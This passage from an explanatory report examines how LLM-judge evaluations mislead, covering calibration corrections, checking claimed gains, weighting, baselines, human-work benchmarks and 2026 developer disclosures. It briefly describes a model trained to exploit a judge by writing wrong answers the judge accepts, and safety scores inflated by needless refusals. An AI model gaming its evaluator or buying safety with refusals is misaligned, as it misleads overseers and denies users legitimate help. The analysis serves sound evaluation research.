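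Strong judges have the same problem on a smaller scale. Even with a J of 0.9, a five-point difference in specificity between two models that are both 60% correct would create a false gain of about two points, which is the size of gain many developers advertise.

Prediction-powered inference has the same problem if it reuses human labels collected for another model. Fiedler shows that λ must then equal 1/J for the estimate to be right on average, which turns the method into the Rogan–Gladen correction. The advantage of prediction-powered inference depends on having human labels for each model.

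Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true scores differed by five points. When the judge's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models gave a larger bias than using the raw scores, and the intervals contained the true value less often. Using separate error rates for each model removed much of the bias but left the intervals wide. With labels for both models, PPI++ intervals contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time as the judge's overall quality varied.

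He then tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without seeing the letter of the final answer, and decided whether it led to the right one. The answer key supplied the true scores. In biology, Gemma answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 71.8%. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead using Mistral Large as the judge:

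| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with labels from both models | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores had the wrong sign. Correcting them with shared error rates kept the wrong sign but by a much larger margin, with an interval far from zero. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge's verdicts on Gemma were almost worthless.

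PPI++ got the sign of the lead right but estimated it at three times its true size, and its interval just excluded the true value. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, so an unlucky sample of those is a likely cause. Doubling the number of labels barely changed the estimate, which became +14.2.

These are small models, and hiding the final answer made the judges' task unusually hard, so errors this large are probably rare with today's best judges. But results in the other subjects show that the problem can also be hard to notice. In mathematics, the two models were nearly equal, and the judge's J values for them did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. In law, Mistral Large's raw scores gave Gemma a lead of 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6, but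 only because the judge overrated both models by about 39 points. It scored them at 72% and 70% when they were right only 33% and 31% of the time.

Fiedler advises developers to report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J with its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to share calibration between models, but an interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing, because small samples can miss important differences. Reliably detecting a drop in specificity from 0.80 to 0.75 takes about 1,090 wrong answers from each model. If 60% of a model's answers are right, people would have to label more than 2,700 answers per model to find that many wrong ones. Checking whether calibration can be shared may therefore take more work than labelling a new set.

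### What correction can't repair

Every method here treats the human labels as the truth, so even a perfect correction only predicts what those labelers would have said. If they reward flattery or overlook factual errors, the corrected scores will have the same bias. Sharing that bias even makes a judge look better, because it raises the judge's kappa. Fixing this requires changing who labels the answers or what they check, for example by giving labelers a search engine and asking them whether each claim is true.

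Correction also fails if a developer measures a judge's error rates and then trains a model to exploit that judge. Suppose the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on ordinary answers. A new model is right 60% of the time, but it has learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts half the time. The judge marks 74% of the model's answers as right, and correcting with the old error rates moves the estimate further from the truth, to 77%. A high J measured before the training doesn't reveal the problem, because it was calculated from answers unlike those the model now writes.

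If people can recognize the trick, new human labels on the finished model's answers would show that specificity had fallen to 0.5, and the correction would then give the true 60%. A small sample could still miss a rarer trick.

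## How should a claim of gains in all three kinds of task be checked?

Suppose a developer announces that its new assistant beats its predecessor in creative writing, safety and reasoning. It reports a win rate for each, based on 500 prompts with no ties, and one LLM judge gave all 1,500 verdicts.

| Task | Win rate | 95% interval | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 58% | 53.7% to 62.3% | Blind comparison by the intended readers |
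| Safety | 61% | 56.7% to 65.3% | Count of harmful answers and of refusals |
| Reasoning | 54% | 49.6% to 58.4% | Answer key |

Sampling error could explain the reasoning figure but is unlikely to explain the other two. Still, the three results are weaker evidence than they look, because they share a judge and therefore its biases. Suppose the two assistants are equally good, but the new one writes longer answers, and the judge picks the longer answer on 10% of pairs regardless of content. If the judge splits the rest evenly, the new assistant wins 55% in all three tasks. The developer should first compare the answers' lengths and rerun the judge with the order of the answers swapped. If the same judge helped to train or choose the new assistant, all three comparisons need new prompts and a new judge.

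For creative writing, the developer should show the same pairs of stories, with the assistants' names removed, to the kind of people who will use the product. If one reader judges each pair, about 300 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference rate of 58%. If readers prefer the new assistant's story in 57% of pairs, the 95% interval runs from 51.4% to 62.6% and supports the judge's result. If they prefer it in 47%, the interval runs from 41.4% to 52.6%, and the judge's 58% reflects only the judge's taste. A result of 53% would be inconclusive without more readers. After the 57% result, the developer could claim that these readers preferred the new assistant's stories somewhat more often than the old one's. To claim that the stories are more varied, the developer would need to compare several stories from each prompt.

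The safety figure is the highest of the three and probably the most misleading. Suppose all 500 prompts are harmful requests, and the old assistant gave harmful answers to 15. If the new one corrected all 15 and the judge split the other 485 pairs evenly, its win rate would be only 51.5%. For corrected answers alone to produce 61%, the old assistant must have given at least 110 harmful answers. If it gave far fewer, much of the lead comes from pairs in which neither answer was harmful or both were, where the judge may have preferred a warmer refusal.

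People should therefore label both assistants' answers under a written policy and count refusals on a matching set of harmless requests. A fall from 15 harmful answers to 5, with no new failures and no rise in refusals, would be a real improvement. The developer could then report that harmful answers to these requests fell from 3% to 1%, which is much more informative than "61% safer". If the number of harmful answers barely changes, or refusals of harmless requests rise sharply, the claim of a general safety gain fails.

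An answer key can support or undermine the reasoning claim with very little extra work. Suppose the new assistant alone is right on 30 questions and the old one alone on 15. The new assistant's accuracy is then three percentage points higher, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.6 points. The developer could claim a gain of about that size on these problems, even though the judge's verdicts could not establish any gain. If each assistant alone is right on 22 questions, there is no sign of better reasoning, and the judge's 54% would not support a claim of clearer explanations either.

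### Averages and weights

The three win rates average 57.7%. An assistant with win rates of 70% in creative writing, 62% in safety and 41% in reasoning would have the same average, even though it had become clearly worse at reasoning. A developer who published only the average would hide that loss.

Real results can diverge much further. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Meta with small language models. One model, trained from scratch on text that another model had rewritten to be safer, scored 96.7 out of 100 on safety. But its ordinary writing won only 1.6% of comparisons with the standard Llama model's. Those scores average about 49, roughly the same as for a model that scored 50 on both.

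Weights matter even when neither candidate has lost ground. Suppose a developer has two candidates, A and B, and measures each against the current assistant:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 66% | 54% |
| Safety | 52% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 50% | 58% |
| Average with equal weights | 56.0% | 55.7% |
| Average with weights of 50%, 25% and 25% | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Average with weights of 20%, 40% and 40% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

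A company that sells a writing app could defend the weights that favour A, and a company that sells an office assistant could defend those that favour B. A leads by 12 points in creative writing and trails by 3 in safety and 8 in reasoning, so it wins whenever:

12 × creative weight > 3 × safety weight + 8 × reasoning weight

If safety gets a third of the weight, A wins when creative writing gets more than 31.7%. Equal weights, which seem neutral, give creative writing 33.3%, just above that threshold.

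The choice of weights sometimes matters very little. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking tasks, has rubrics whose weights experienced bankers agreed on. Tripling the weight of one category at a time moved no model by more than one place. The choice of tests can matter more. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking that combined six tests, two of which ordered the models almost identically and so counted the same ability twice. Removing one of them sent the leading model to fourth place, although the ranking as a whole changed little. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) notes that leaving a result out also changes the weights. For example, a developer who reports creative writing and reasoning but not safety has given safety a weight of zero.

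The formula for combining results affects how easily a developer can game them. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), large gains on relatively few tasks can change the order of a ranking based on average scores. A ranking based on the average win rate against other models is harder to change, because a model has to overtake others on many tasks. But a model's win rate also depends on which other models are included. Partly for that reason, HELM Capabilities, a collection of tests for language models, used average scores in 2025.

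A developer can avoid most of these problems by publishing the three results separately and setting the weights for any combined score before the test. Weights based on how often people use the assistant for each kind of task make sense for writing and reasoning, but they work badly for safety because harmful requests are rare and would count for almost nothing. A better rule for safety is a limit on harmful answers that gains elsewhere cannot offset.

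### Changes from one release to the next

Suppose version 1 wins 60% of comparisons against a fixed baseline. A year later, version 2 wins 66% against the same baseline, but the developer has changed the judge. If version 1's saved answers win 65% under the new judge, only one of the six points comes from the assistant. A new set of prompts causes the same problem, which the developer can correct by running both versions on the new set. Both checks are possible only if the developer has kept version 1 and its old answers.

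An older baseline makes every result look better. If each version beats the one before it 58% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the newest beats the version two releases back 66% of the time and the version three back 72%. A developer could raise all three figures in the invented announcement just by choosing an older baseline.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the baseline affects a ranking. It used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on 750 prompts, with five LLM judges, for a total of about 866,000 comparisons. For a given judge, changing from the worst baseline to the best raised Kendall's tau with Arena's ranking by 0.18 to 0.31. Changing from the worst judge to the best raised it by 0.18 when every model was compared with every other. The two choices matter about equally, but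 developers usually take much more care over the judge.

The strongest model, o3, was often a poor baseline because it beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a middling model as the baseline when ranking many models. To evaluate an upgrade, they would compare the two versions directly, as the invented announcement does.

Even a direct comparison can't show that either version is good enough. Suppose the old assistant wins only 30% of comparisons with the best rival, and the new one beats the old one 58% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the new one would win only 37% of comparisons with that rival. The rival may also be inadequate, since every current model might give dangerous answers to the same medical questions.

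### Human work as a fixed standard

Finished human work is a standard that doesn't change when a new model appears. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations and data analyses. Each comes with the client's instructions, any files needed and the work a professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9. Evaluators compared an AI agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's.

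In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3% for the model of that name, which corresponds to 99 of 240. The 95% intervals are about 1% to 5% and 35% to 48%, so chance can't explain the rise.

Better tools explain part of the increase, however. For a 2026 update of the index, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes agents with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work. This was more support than the models had before, and the human standard did not change.

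The update also includes a model that was much better than its predecessors but still not good enough. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Its design for an engagement ring was far better than earlier models' designs, but the evaluators still found it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude. A pairwise comparison with the older models would have shown the improvement but not that the design was still unprofessional.

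Three evaluators decided the original results by majority vote, and Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Because almost every project failed, two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would have agreed 94.2% of the time. The same agreement rate for a current model that passes about 41% of projects would be much stronger evidence that evaluators agree beyond chance.

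The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, an agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers tuned it on four earlier models until its overall acceptance rate matched people's, about 3%, and then tested it on two newer ones:

| Model | People's automation rate | Automated judge's rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

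The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly exaggerated the newer ones' success. If the researchers had replaced people with this judge when Opus 4.8 appeared, more than half of the reported 18.8% would have come from the change of judge. One of GPT-5.5's submissions suggests why. It included an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

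OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also uses human work as its standard, but for more self-contained tasks. It includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing legal documents, sales forecasts and nursing notes. The experts who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. On a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared unlabelled work by people and models, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work 47.6% of the time.

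An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. If chance alone would give 50%, the grader had only about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. It also agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, a pattern Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. They recommend human experts as the main graders.

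GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out in the same month, but the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks were shorter, averaging seven hours of human work, and had precise instructions, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects required design, video or 3D modelling. A claim that a model "matches professionals" therefore means little without the list of tasks.

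A human standard can also become too easy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports wins or ties on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that increasingly strong models could replace the human baseline. That would leave room to measure further gains, but the standard would no longer be fixed.

Both tests measure paid work and give no separate scores for creative writing, safety and reasoning, so neither can confirm the invented announcement. The developer could still borrow their method. Editors could say which of the assistant's stories they would accept from a paid writer, and the assistant's reasoning scores could be compared with those of human candidates on the same exam. For safety, trained advisers could answer the same borderline requests as the assistant. These checks might show, for example, that editors accepted only 4% of the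 old assistant's stories and 6% of the new one's, despite the 58% win rate.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

DeepSeek gives more detail than most developers in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The report compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2,837 Chinese creative writing prompts. DeepSeek's model won 77.5% of comparisons on writing quality and 60.0% on following instructions. The report also gives wins, losses and ties for 18 kinds of writing. Gemini was a demanding baseline because DeepSeek had found it to be the best outside model for Chinese writing.

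The overall figures hide a weak result on song lyrics, where DeepSeek's model followed the instructions better on only 8 of 30 prompts, although with 18 categories, one result that bad could be luck. DeepSeek also reports a loss, which is unusual. On 196 difficult prompts, its model won 45.9% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.5 won 52.0%. DeepSeek concludes that Claude has an advantage, but counting ties as half a win, the interval for the DeepSeek model's win rate runs from about 40% to 54%, so the two may be equal.

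DeepSeek does not say who or what judged the writing, whether the judge saw the answers in both orders, or whether the same prompts guided training. It also gives no confidence intervals, but with 2,837 prompts, sampling error is the smallest of these concerns. For a separate test of 30 office tasks, it does say that people judged the work blind. Its reasoning results are easier to trust because most were checked with answer keys, program tests or Lean. The evaluation sections have no safety results, so a reader can't tell whether the gains came with more harmful answers or more refusals.

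Tan and colleagues claim gains in quality, factual accuracy and safety. They publish their judges' instructions and the number of test prompts, and the abstract's "strong gains across multiple axes" has numbers behind it. But the three main results come from three separately trained models:

| Trained for | Quality win rate | Targeted score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 86.3% | |
| Factual accuracy | 84.0% | 42.3 to 57.6 |
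| Safety | 73.6% | 76.9 to 91.1 |

The baseline was a Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters, far weaker than any current assistant. In the first two experiments, gpt-oss-120b both supplied the training rewards and graded the finished models, with the same instructions for judging quality. The 86.3% could therefore include gains from exploiting the judge. Some of the improvement appears to be real, since the model's average on eight tests with answer keys also rose, from 47.6 to 50.8. In the safety experiment, a smaller Llama judge guided the training and gpt-oss-120b only graded the result, so the 73.6% is somewhat better evidence.

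Company announcements for the public usually disclose much less. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. It doesn't give the number of prompts, the grader, a confidence interval or either model's error rate. Without the error rates, readers can't tell whether the share of answers with errors fell from 30% to 9.6% or from 1% to 0.32%.

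OpenAI also designed the update to give shorter answers, which leave less room for mistakes. If each factual statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 statements has at least one error 33% of the time, and an answer with 6 has one 11% of the time. The share of answers with an error falls by 66%, even though each statement is no more accurate. Users may well prefer the shorter answer, but OpenAI would have to report errors per statement to show that the model had become more reliable.

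Some researchers did much more to check their judges. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tested a training method for creative writing with three LLM judges from different companies and three professional annotators, who compared 500 pairs each. The annotators preferred the trained model 70.5% of the time. They were unanimous on 70.8% of pairs, compared with the roughly 38% expected if each had independently chosen the trained model 70.5% of the time. The trained model was compared with the same small model before training, so the result supports the method but doesn't show that the stories are good. *Writer-R1* (2026) used four LLM judges and four human experts, and its researchers acknowledge that the ranking of some models depended on the judge.

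### What a report should disclose

Each of these items would expose a particular error:

- Wins, losses, ties and an interval for each task would expose a gain that is only noise, or a loss that an average hides.
- The source of the prompts, and whether the developer trained on similar ones, would expose a gain that may not carry over to other users.
- The baseline's exact version and settings, with a result against a strong current rival, would expose an easy opponent.
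- The judge's name and instructions, and any part it played in training or in choosing the version, would expose a model tuned to its judge.
- Results in both answer orders, with average lengths, would expose a preference for position or length.
- Human labels on a random sample of each assistant's answers would expose a judge that is more lenient with one of them.
- The number of versions tested would expose a winner that was merely lucky.
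- Harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, each as a rate, would expose safety bought with needless refusals.
- Accuracy against an answer key would expose explanations that became more convincing without becoming more correct.
- Any weights, and the date when the developer fixed them, would expose a ranking that depends on weights chosen afterwards.
- The share of answers that meet a fixed standard, such as acceptable professional work, would expose an assistant that is better than the last one but still not good enough.
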